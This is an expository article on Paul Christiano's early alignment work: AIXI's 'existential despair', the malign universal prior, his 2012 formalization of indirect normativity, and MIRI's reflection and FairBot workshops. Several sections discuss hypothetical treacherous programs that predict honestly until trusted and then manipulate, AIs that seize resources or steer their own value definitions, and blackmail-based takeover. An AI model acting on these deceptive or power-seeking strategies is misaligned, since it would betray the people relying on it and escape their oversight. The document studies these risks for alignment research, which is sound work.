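# Paul Christiano's early writing on AI alignment, 2011–2013

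## What problem was Christiano working on in 2011?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. In 2011 he was a mathematics undergraduate at MIT, where he did research on data structures, quantum cryptography and optimization algorithms. AI safety was then a small field that barely existed in academia. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The main organisations were the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In December 2010 Christiano had posted an idea for using cryptography to contain an AI that its builders do not trust. A year later he was writing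 about a different problem, which was how to specify in exact mathematical terms what such a system should do.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose utility function matches human values. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Writing such a function for human values by hand looked hopeless, because the writer would have to score outcomes that nobody has imagined, and a powerful optimizer will sacrifice anything that carries no score. Yudkowsky liked the example of boredom. If the function leaves out the human taste for novelty, the best-scoring future might be one pleasant experience replayed forever. A longer list of values would help, but its writer would have no way to know when it was complete.

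In 2004 Yudkowsky had suggested having the AI work out the values itself. Under "coherent extrapolated volition" it would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. This mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere, because somebody still has to specify the calculation, which has to start from some description of actual human beings. Bostrom (2014) still counted the idea among the candidates for a first-best solution, but granted that it might be very difficult to implement.

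### The universal prior and AIXI

Christiano's posts of December 2011 rely on the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s and which gives exact definitions of "simple" and "likely". It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints data, and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^−L. Suppose the data so far are 010101. Program A, 10 bits long, prints 01 over and over. Program B, 16 bits long, prints 010101 and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but A has weight 1/1,024 and B has weight 1/65,536, a ratio of 64 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the next bit would be 0 with probability 64/65, about 98.5%.

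The real prior sums over every program that fits the data. No computer can carry out this sum, because there is no general method for determining which programs will ever finish. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a short program that runs for a trillion years before it prints anything counts as much as a quick one of the same length.

Marcus Hutter built an ideal agent, AIXI, on this foundation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the framework as a repeated exchange in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print its observations and rewards. It keeps the programs that fit its history, weights them by length, calculates the expected reward of each available action, and takes the action with the highest.

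A common criticism of AIXI on LessWrong was that it treats itself as separate from the world it models. Bensinger (2014) later explained this criticism at length in *The Problem with AIXI*. In AIXI's hypotheses, only action bits and sensory bits pass between the agent and the world, so it cannot predict its own destruction and might drop an anvil on its hardware to see what happens. Punishing it as it reaches for the anvil helps only with dangers its programmers foresee.

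### AIXI and Existential Despair

Christiano considered self-destruction a relatively mild failure. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, posted to LessWrong on December 8, 2011, he argued that a physical approximation of AIXI will probably come to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and then behave erratically.

Christiano imagines the agent on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output. The universe outside has simple laws, which the agent can infer. Given those laws, he allows 10,000 more bits to specify the signals on the two wires. He first considers an agent that can do perfect induction. In Model 1, the agent's outputs set the voltages on the output wire and physics governs everything else. In Model 2, physics governs everything and the agent's outputs have no effect. The right voltages still appear under Model 2, because the agent's computer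 is part of the physical universe and drives the wire. Both models therefore predict every input perfectly. They differ only about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, and AIXI chooses its actions by comparing what would happen under each choice.

Model 2 is shorter because it needs no clause connecting the outputs to the wire. Christiano puts the saving at around 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 more weight by a factor of 2^10,000. Every action earns the same reward under Model 2, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent would behave well if Model 1 then decided its actions, but many other models lie between the two in length. Christiano's deliberately silly Model 3 is the same as Model 2, except that a large reward follows if the agent ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. This exception adds far fewer than 10,000 bits. An agent following Model 3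 will try the string, get no reward, and go on to Model 4, which has a different string. Christiano expected the agent to do something equally arbitrary, though not exactly this.

A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and Christiano considered whether its limits might keep it from favoring Model 2. The agent cannot simulate a universe that includes itself. It can check Model 1 against nearly every bit on the output wire but Model 2 against only a few, so it may keep preferring Model 1 out of ignorance. Christiano thought it unwise to rely on this, because a sensible reasoner should give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics accounts for all the bits, including those it had no time to check. And if the agent can observe its own hardware, or even one physical cause of the signal on the wire, Model 1 loses most of its advantage.

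Commenters objected to several of these steps. One pointed out that for every program in which a given string adds reward, there is an equally long program in which it subtracts the same amount, so the silly models should cancel out. The post had already conceded that they might, but called this "outlandishly unlikely". Another argued that a computable agent could never entertain Model 2, because running the model means simulating the agent, including the agent's own simulations, and so on without end. Christiano replied that he could not simulate himself either, and still believed that physics produced his behaviour. A later commenter objected that Hutter's definition gives a hypothesis the agent's actions without adding to its complexity. This spares a program the complexity of explaining the outputs, but Model 1 must still specify where in the physical world they go, and Christiano was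 counting the complexity of doing that.

The argument is weakest on whether the silly models cancel, which nobody in the thread calculated. Later mathematics gives some reason to doubt that they must. The length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language changes the error bounds only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found cases in which an unlucky or adversarial choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Their result removes the general assurance that strange hypotheses balance out, though it does not concern an agent in a box with two wires.

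Christiano told a commenter that the post was the first of a long series on open problems in Friendly AI. He concluded that even an agent that merely behaves coherently in the physical world would probably require progress on reflection, a system's ability to reason correctly about its own beliefs and reasoning. He later worked on reflection at MIRI's workshops.

### Defining a person by the simplest program

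Christiano was meanwhile writing about "formal instructions" on his blog, Ordinary Ideas. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people* described this as work on how to win if the first advanced AIs are oracles, systems that only answer questions, and added, "Things are still vague but I think we have a viable attack here." On December 22, Christiano wrote about the wider subject on LessWrong in a short post, *Some thoughts on AI, Philosophy, and Safety*, which drew 23 comments.

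*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, December 15, 2011) describes the obstacle that lasted longest. An instruction that refers to a human being needs a mathematical stand-in for that person. An obvious candidate is the simplest program that reproduces recorded data about the person, but that program may not model the person at all.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives an example in which the data are what somebody types. One program simulates the typist and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning and then picks out the keyboard. The third may well be the shortest, because the early universe is easier to describe than a room with a person in it. This hardly matters for prediction, but it matters for a definition, because the stand-in is meant to show what the person would say to a new question,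 and a program that simulates the history of the universe has no obvious place to enter the question. Model 1 and Model 2 differ in the same way, since they agree perfectly on the recorded data but disagree about what would have happened in other cases.

Xu's fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and print what the typist types. This is alarming because, if they want to influence whoever relies on the prediction, they can print the truth until the program gains credence and then print something else.

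### The 2016 argument and the debate since

Christiano developed this possibility in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, which is the source of the claim that the universal prior is "malign". He reasons from the point of view of beings in a simple universe who realise that short programs contain their world. They look for places in other universes where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions, especially a version of it that gives their own world a short description. They choose among those places by importance, predict the data that an observer there would see, and write their predictions, altered where it suits them, into some feature of their world that a short program could read.

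Xu argues that a treacherous program need not be longer than an honest one, because nobody has to add the treachery to the code. The program contains only physical laws, starting conditions and a place to read the output. Life evolves as the program runs, and its plans add nothing to the program's length, which doesn't depend on running time. For Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few fixed rules, Xu estimates about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, or 16 bytes in all. The 8-byte figure is a guess, because no one has produced such a pattern.

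An honest program must also specify a universe, so the comparison depends on how many bits each side needs to point to the right data. The simulated beings have an advantage here because they can work out their target by reasoning. Xu supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior worth attacking, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those targets multiplies the simulated beings' weight by between 10^9 and 10^12, which is worth 30 to 40 bits. That would decide the outcome only if the two sides are otherwise close, and nobody has measured whether they are.

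The sharpest doubts concern whether the simulated beings could carry out the plan. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that the universal prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a program can simulate only computable worlds, and nobody in a computable world can use the exact prior. People there might instead use a practical approximation, which would presumably favour fast programs. A program that has to run a whole universe before it prints a bit is very slow, so the approximation would give it little weight. On this view, the beings cannot work out how to use their influence over the exact prior, and they have no influence over the practical predictors that they can understand.

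One respondent compared the simulated beings to an expert who competes with nine others to advise a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Another respondent accepted the criticism but preferred to say the hypothetical is confused, since everything depends on how anyone got access to such a prior. The expert analogy shows that influence without full simulation is possible in ordinary life, but it doesn't show how well rough guesses would work across universes, where the attackers get no feedback and must predict particular data bit by bit.

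LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, including one by Charlie Steiner, who accepts in the title that the prior is malign but adds "It's not a big deal". Christiano also raised a related worry about systems that people do build. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he observes that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalize in ways its makers would not endorse. He concludes that this is an alignment problem, a claim that doesn't depend on beings in other universes.

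The most careful recent treatment is *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), by a sceptic who was partly persuaded. Wyeth had assumed that the universal prior is a good way to reason, so if it gave simulation serious weight, people should too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer. It also allows for observations from inside a star or a dust cloud, so it needs extra bits to specify that its observations come from a robot's camera. The hypothesis of meddling simulators supplies much of that information in fewer bits, because simulators would bother only with decision makers. The theory does not represent the reasoner as part of the world, and this defect is also behind AIXI's despair.

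Wyeth still guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The danger requires simulators whose universe is simple and produces life fairly early, and who have computing power to spare and care a great deal about strangers in other universes. The simulated hypothesis also loses weight every time an important moment passes without interference. In the comments, one reader proposed restricting induction to programs below a fixed length and running time, which keeps a limit on the total prediction error. Another replied that a limit on the total does not determine when the errors occur, so a hypothesis with aims of its own could save them for an important decision. The second reader offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why such limits rule out the danger.

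An AI could have a goal whose definition mentions the simplest program matching certain data, and try to reason out what that program would do, without anyone computing the exact prior. This matters because much of the reassurance in this debate comes from the thought that nobody will ever run that prior. Christiano put a definition of this kind at the centre of *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), published four months after he described the hazard.

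## How did the 2012 proposal define human values, and does it work?

Christiano wrote most of *A formalization of indirect normativity* as a visitor at FHI and published it on Ordinary Ideas on April 21, 2012. Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers any plan that gives an AI a procedure for determining its values instead of a list of them. Coherent extrapolated volition is one such plan, but nobody had written it out exactly. Christiano wanted a definition exact enough that someone could in principle write it as code, run it for an absurdly long time and read off the answer. His procedure gives an emulation of a human (a program that behaves as that person's brain would) a hypothetical environment with vast resources, and adopts whatever values the emulation eventually settles on.

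Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal to pass a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He did not offer it as a solution. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), the LessWrong post announcing the essay, he told readers that they "wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". Because the proposal is precise, critics can object to a particular step instead of arguing about what it means, as they would with a vaguer plan. He also thought time was short. With a catastrophe threatening, he preferred to work on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

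### A person, a computer and a number

The definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain. Nobody could build a brain emulation in 2012, so Christiano defined H as the simplest model that fits a large amount of recorded data about the person, found by searching through the possible models. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later LessWrong thread about what to call the proposal, he described this part as putting a human in a box and modelling what goes in and what comes out. This method has a problem Christiano had already pointed out in December 2011, because the simplest model may not be a model of the person.

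T is the computer the person uses, which has unlimited memory and speed but no intelligence of its own. One commenter feared that specifying such a machine would be as hard as building a safe oracle. Christiano answered that either the textbook definition of a Turing machine or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory would be enough.

Even so, the person could ruin the process by accidentally starting a program that never ends. T could abandon any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations eventually, which rules out any fixed limit. A commenter suggested keeping the limit and giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever halt. No real computer can do this for every program, but that matters less here because T only has to exist as a definition.

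Christiano said that the process would probably just output a number, U, which the AI tries to make as high as possible, rather than a utility function written by the person. This confused several readers, because a fixed calculation has a fixed answer, which it seems the AI can't raise. But the people inside the calculation have enough computing power to simulate our world, including the AI and everything it does, so they can judge how things went and return a score. The AI then has to treat its decision as also determining what an exact simulation of it decides. Agents reason this way under updateless decision theory, which LessWrong contributors were developing at the time.

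One commenter compared the arrangement to a trade. The AI has power over our world but aims only to get a high number from people in a hypothetical one. Those people control only the number, but they care about our world, so they return a high number if the AI makes it good. Christiano liked the freedom this gives them, because they could, for example, reward the AI for replacing itself with a very different kind of agent.

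### Choosing without computing

One reader compared the plan to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon to work on the problem. A defender replied that nobody has to run the process, and that the AI can start on weak hardware because it only has to reason about what the process would probably output. Christiano later said that the AI would choose the action with the highest expected value given its uncertainty about U, without having to predict exactly what the process would do.

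In an invented example, U runs from 0 to 1 and an AI needs metal. It can strip an inhabited city quickly or mine an empty asteroid more slowly. Stripping the city scores 0 if the people inside the definition would care about its residents, and 1 if they would not. Mining the asteroid scores 0.95 either way because of the delay. An AI that gives indifference a 1% chance expects only 0.01 from the city, so it chooses the asteroid. It would prefer the city only if it were more than 95% sure that the people would be indifferent, and it can choose the asteroid without knowing what they would conclude about any difficult moral question.

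The example depends on where the 1% comes from. Christiano supposed that the AI can carry out any reasoning that humans can, so it would avoid whatever humans suspect is bad according to U, such as torture. A commenter challenged this with a thought experiment in which the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain data (a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) instead of the data itself, and begins with a brute-force search for data that match the hash. U stays the same, and humans who know where the hash came from can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI that has only the formula cannot work this out.

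Christiano replied that the AI need not rely on the formula. It could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, then use their models or ask them. The critic doubted that an early AI would have the computing power to form a usable model of a human, and wondered what it could ask when nobody knows how to formalize "torture". The critic seems to have had the stronger argument. Almost a decade later, Christiano himself wrote that a basic concern about the 2012 definition was that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about anything so abstract.

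An AI in this position might still be dangerous, because resources help with almost any goal, including finding out what U is. One commenter pointed out that it might consume the universe for computing power. Another coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that acts destructively until it learns what its values are, and worried that this one might never stop. A third thought that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world would also see that it should avoid wrecking the world in the process, and was more worried that the AI would do nothing.

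Christiano himself worried that the AI might decide it lives in a simulation whose owner has perverse motives, because it would probably learn about its surroundings by assuming that they are a draw from the universal prior. He expected a properly formulated decision theory to avoid this, and thought that if it did not, researchers would have to face the problem anyway.

### Life inside the definition

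Other objections concern what would happen to the person. A commenter imagined somebody shut in a box for life to answer a single obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone's cancer, who after ten years might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to live. They could also create a community from copies of themselves, emulations of others, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

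This answers the worry about boredom but gives the first inhabitant a lot to do. Someone who can have anything has good reason to put the work off, and the same commenter thought that the slide into pure pleasure could start innocently, with creating an attractive companion. Another argued that the first person would have to build a productive society while keeping both its values and their own from drifting, and called this "far too hard for one person". A third objected on moral grounds that finding a world like Earth by brute force would mean simulating a great many others, some of them hellish, which no decent person would do.

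Christiano himself raised another problem. Anyone who woke up beside an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter in the thread made a related objection. If egoism is the right morality, or if human values have a large selfish component, the emulated people might direct the AI to serve them at the expense of the biological humans who built it. The commenter thought coherent extrapolated volition had the same problem.

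Commenters also disputed whether the AI could control the people inside. If the number depends on the AI's choices, those people will be reasoning about what it will do, which might let it steer them towards a standard that is easy to satisfy. One commenter briefly thought this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The reply was that the people inside should keep the AI out of their world, taking no input and running no copy of it while they work. But they have to model the AI at some point, or the number would not depend on what it does. Another commenter therefore read the rule as a precaution that they could drop once they understood enough theory, and the critic accepted that the danger was of the same kind as running any other unsafe AI there.

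### Can people do the philosophy?

Even if the person stays sane and the AI predicts them well, the person still has to reach good conclusions. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, doubted that anyone knows how to ensure this. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), he argued that an AI needs answers to open problems in nearly every major area of philosophy. Its builders could solve these in advance, have the AI use human philosophers as a black box, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it. Christiano's proposal uses a human as a black box. Wei Dai worried that people who cannot check their ideas by experiment or proof tend to diverge in their views, as they do over politics and religion. He thought the environment in the 2012 proposal seemed fairly benign, but very unlike the settings in which people have made philosophical progress.

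Wei Dai and Christiano argued about this some years later, using a simpler case. An AI keeps a group of people in a secure box, gathers as much power as it can, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. Wei Dai thought 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people alive might give a reasonable answer. Christiano thought a single person with a day to think would be good enough, and that a group of ten with ten days would be better still. Wei Dai wanted people who could eventually solve every important philosophical problem, and who could refrain from using their enormous power until they knew how to use it safely. Christiano asked only that they become smarter while preserving their values, since they could then do it again. By that standard, they would fail only if they reached a level from which they could find no way to improve.

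He also argued that deliberating in the box is about as risky as deliberating anywhere else. This is a good defence of the box, which could grow into something like a small city and then a small country, but a weaker one of the 2012 definition, in which one mind begins alone with an infinitely powerful computer.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, objected to calling such a process a definition of human values, because observers outside it can already list ways it could fail. Social pressure could go wrong, the people could become "very twisted" in their ideal environment, or they could choose what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks wonderful on inspection but hides something terrible. He argued that if we can recognise these outcomes as failures, we must be judging them by some standard other than the process's output.

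A commenter replied that the people inside can make the same list, and can prevent any fault that anyone can anticipate by quarantining parts of the process and watching them from outside. Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", because any problem can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these dangers himself, but other people might not, or might do so only after altering their own minds. Adding more people would help with this, but would also increase the risk from social pressure. Another commenter suggested that the participants need only start with a critical set of considerations, from which they could work out the rest. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of human values is a direct way to supply some of those considerations.

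Christiano doubted that such a theory would find a utility function already present in people's behaviour. A person may be made up of processes with different goals, or may have preferences that change over time and with the options available. His approach lets people reflect until their views settle, and requires no prior account of how their minds are organised. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's point, because views can also settle on something bad.

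### The blackmail argument

In 2013 the LessWrong user cousin_it, who had asked Christiano to announce the proposal there, reported a new argument against it. Christiano had heard the argument in private and, according to cousin_it, agreed that it was serious. cousin_it called it X and did not describe it, because it involved "basilisks", a subject that Yudkowsky had banned from the site. The name goes back to a 2010 post by the user Roko about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it.

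cousin_it wrote that there was only one obvious way to combine the two ideas. Presumably it is that the people inside the definition, who can simulate or reason about any mind they like, would come across powerful agents elsewhere that make threats. An agent whose threat succeeded would control the number, and through it the AI. This is a reconstruction, but Yudkowsky's response fits it. He did not think the proposal was on the right track anyway, and gave a high probability that X was either no problem or something he had thought of years before. He then granted that blackmail could let a remote attacker take over an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. In his view this applied to a wide class of AIs, whether or not they used indirect normativity. Nobody yet knew how to describe an agent that is safe from blackmail, and he said that MIRI's workshops were working on it.

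Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, doubted that blackmail differs from ordinary bargaining against a much stronger party. In his own variant of the proposal, researchers inside the definition could notice any danger we can notice now and refuse to bargain until they were ready. He thought it more plausible that the AI outside would lose such a bargain and stop pursuing its goal. That would be a fault in the AI's decision theory, which a definition of values does not supply.

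### What became of the proposal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the proposal in a short box on two recent, "half-baked" ideas. The other idea was his own "Hail Mary", in which an AI tries to do what it guesses superintelligences elsewhere would want. He gave much more space to coherent extrapolated volition in his chapter on indirect normativity.

Christiano soon wrote, in *What is paul-boxing?*, that newer ideas had mostly superseded the boxed human, which Bostrom called the "crypt", and that the box had never really been necessary. The part he still thought important was "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what people value from what they would actually do in a favourable environment. He apologised for never naming the proposal, explaining that its details had changed so much that it was unclear what a name should refer to. By then he advised against defining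 values through a model of a mind. A rough description of people is enough to support an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", and to justify asking them when the time comes.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano extended the same approach to how the AI makes decisions. He left open the possibility that an AI could take over the work of getting decision theory right too. The usual view was that designers must do this before they build anything, but he found the case for it "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed".

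His 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents seems to build on the 2012 essay, though this is an inference. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The agent still relies on the judgment of a hypothetical, better-informed human, but that human judges the next action, and the designers can check some of the agent's predictions of these judgments by asking the real overseer.

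Iterated amplification, which Christiano set out with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018, also resembles the 2012 proposal. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones and answers it with the help of several copies of an AI. The AI then learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. In the 2012 proposal, a person likewise had helpers and could build better ones, but inside a calculation that nobody could run.

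Christiano himself connected the next later version of the idea to the 2012 proposal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how to make an AI report what it knows. Its running example is a vault in which a diamond may be missing although the cameras show it in place. Honest answers to such narrow questions would not tell anyone whether a distant future is good, so the report has a section on defining a utility function by indirect normativity. In this approach, people today judge a possible future by delegating the question to people slightly later in that future, who can delegate it again.

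When asked how this differed from the 2012 version, Christiano said that it relies on predictions any power-seeking AI should be able to make. It also concerns people living in the real world under their AI's protection, while the earlier version relied on hypothetical people whose strange situation might lead them to bad conclusions. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were helping to define a utility function. The questioner objected that the chain may lead to futures so unlikely that an AI has no reason to be good at predicting them. Christiano saw a different problem, which is that people who grow wiser may notice a mistake in their own history but not report it, because doing so would steer the AI towards a future in which they don't exist. He wrote that it was not clear how to handle this.

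*How is ARC planning to use ELK?* says that ARC wanted AI to give people time and safety to work out what they want, while keeping their options open, rather than settle moral questions for them. It adds that every proposal to replace ordinary moral deliberation with an AI solution had seemed "really bad".

Other researchers kept looking for a goal they could write down once. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a program, far too demanding to run, that starts from models of brains and derives the values of each brain's "rational self". In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one questioner preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it assumes less about what morality is. QACI, by Tamsin Leake, locates a question and its answer as data in the physical world, then works out what the answer to a different question would have been. This resembles asking H. In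 Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, the AI infers which agents brought it into existence and what they wanted. A commenter on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* thought QACI and PreDCA both reflected a wish for the simplest possible one-shot method, and contrasted them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people keep correcting the system as it learns. Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper that helped establish learning from human feedback.

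## What did Christiano contribute to MIRI's research workshops?

In November 2012 Christiano, by then at UC Berkeley, spent a week working on the problem of reflection with Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits him with the central idea of letting a formal system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The four spent most of the week showing that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they reached a version that looked workable.

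MIRI had mostly done outreach until then. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the success of that week suggested the idea of holding research workshops, and five followed in 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Christiano as a participant in the three-week workshop in April, the week on decision theory in September, and the week on logic and probability in December. It does not list him for the July or November workshops. He also worked on these problems between workshops, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) mentions this research among the work that the December results built on.

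### Why an AI would need to trust itself

MIRI expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code or build successors. If the AI accepts a change only when it can prove that the change is safe, and its successor will also act on proofs, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same mathematical system, the AI has to prove this about its own system.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every sentence could therefore prove every sentence, including 1 = 2. A consistent system can prove that another system is reliable only if the other is weaker, so in the most obvious design each generation of AI would have to use weaker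 mathematics than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

Alfred Tarski had found a related limit in the 1930s. No sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences. If it did, one could write the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it is not true.

The four researchers released a draft paper in March 2013. The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes two standard responses to Tarski. One is a tower of languages, each of which defines truth for the languages below it but not for itself. The other leaves the liar sentence neither true nor false, but then many harmless self-referential statements have no truth value either.

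### Knowing your own probabilities, almost

Christiano's alternative gives every sentence a probability. The probabilities have to be coherent, meaning that theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the rest fit a single probability distribution over all the consistent ways to assign true or false to the sentences. The language also contains a symbol, P, for these same probabilities. The difficulty is making the system's claims about P match the probabilities it assigns.

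A perfect match is impossible. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows this with a sentence that amounts to "the probability of this sentence is below 1". Suppose the system knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives the sentence a probability below 1, it is certain that the sentence is true, so the probability must be 1. If it gives the sentence a probability of 1, it is certain that the sentence is false, so the probability must be 0.

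The draft asks for slightly less. If the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the system must be certain that it does:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The authors call this the reflection principle. The quotation marks indicate that the system's own symbol P is applied to a coded name for φ. The principle does not require the converse, and the system never has to determine an exact value.

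Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2", and suppose that P(G) is 0.4. Since 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the system assigns probability 1 to P(G) being in that range, and therefore to P(G) being below 1/2. But that is G itself, so P(G) must be 1, which contradicts the assumption. If P(G) is 0.6, the system assigns probability 1 to P(G) being above 1/2, which makes G false, so P(G) must be 0. The same reasoning rules out every other value except 1/2, which leads to no contradiction because any range that strictly contains 1/2 extends to both sides of it. The system assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, and in every narrower range around 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

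From outside the system, we can see that P(G) is exactly 1/2, which makes G false. The system can't follow this reasoning because it is not certain that it obeys the reflection principle. According to the draft, such certainty would bring the contradiction back. Christiano thought the loss of exactness was small, and remarked that he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either.

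Sentences like G can describe ordinary situations. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) imagines that Alice has an insecure boss who will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She is useless at acting, so she will get the promotion if and only if she believes her chance of getting it is below 1/2.

### Proving that such beliefs exist

The proof starts from any coherent set of probabilities, Q, and lists every true statement about Q of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b". It then collects all the coherent sets of probabilities that assign probability 1 to every statement on the list. Q obeys the reflection principle if it belongs to the resulting collection.

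For G alone, this can be drawn as a graph, with the value that Q gives to G on the horizontal axis and the values that members of the collection can give it on the vertical axis. If Q gives G a value below 1/2, every member must give it 1, and if Q gives it a value above 1/2, every member must give it 0. At exactly 1/2, the list leaves open which side the value is on, so members can give G any value from 0 to 1. The graph is therefore a step with a vertical line at 1/2, and it crosses the diagonal where both values are 1/2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing for all sentences at once, provided that the space of probabilities and the collections have certain geometrical properties, which the paper proves they have.

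The main theorem in the first version of the draft was missing a prime mark, so as printed it covered only sentences that do not mention P, for which the result is trivial. The proof did establish the intended, stronger claim. Christiano promised a correction after a LessWrong reader noticed the error.

A more serious limit is that Kakutani's theorem proves that a crossing exists but gives no way to find it. No program could compute these probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that a coherent system gives probability 1 to every theorem, including the correct output of every program that finishes, so it represents what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever. Yudkowsky said from the start that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version and could show a self-modifying agent using it.

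Workshop participants also applied the idea to set theory. If every condition defines a set, there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and it belongs to itself if and only if it doesn't. If membership is probabilistic, this set can belong to itself with probability 1/2. MIRI (2013) reported that a probabilistic set theory of this kind was still strong enough for ordinary mathematical reasoning.

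The draft ends with the suggestion that Tarski's limit comes, in a way, from insisting on complete certainty, which leaves no room for even the smallest error. This seems fair as a comment on the liar sentence, but it is less useful to an AI that must decide whether to trust a successor, since the system cannot assert the principle that makes its own beliefs trustworthy. Christiano presented a later version of the draft at Harvard on October 15, 2013.

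### Programs that cooperate by proof

Participants in the April workshop improved the reflection principle and also produced a second paper, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The paper has six authors, and MIRI credits the framework to Patrick LaVictoire, so Christiano's contribution is harder to identify than in the work on truth.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but each gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had shown that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. But adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as Andrew Critch, another participant in the April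 workshop, notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

The paper's FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

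FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, though this is less obvious. Each program's choice depends on the other's, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let S be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof of S and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had shown this earlier in an unpublished draft. The argument makes good use of the theorem behind the Löbian obstacle, and it works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

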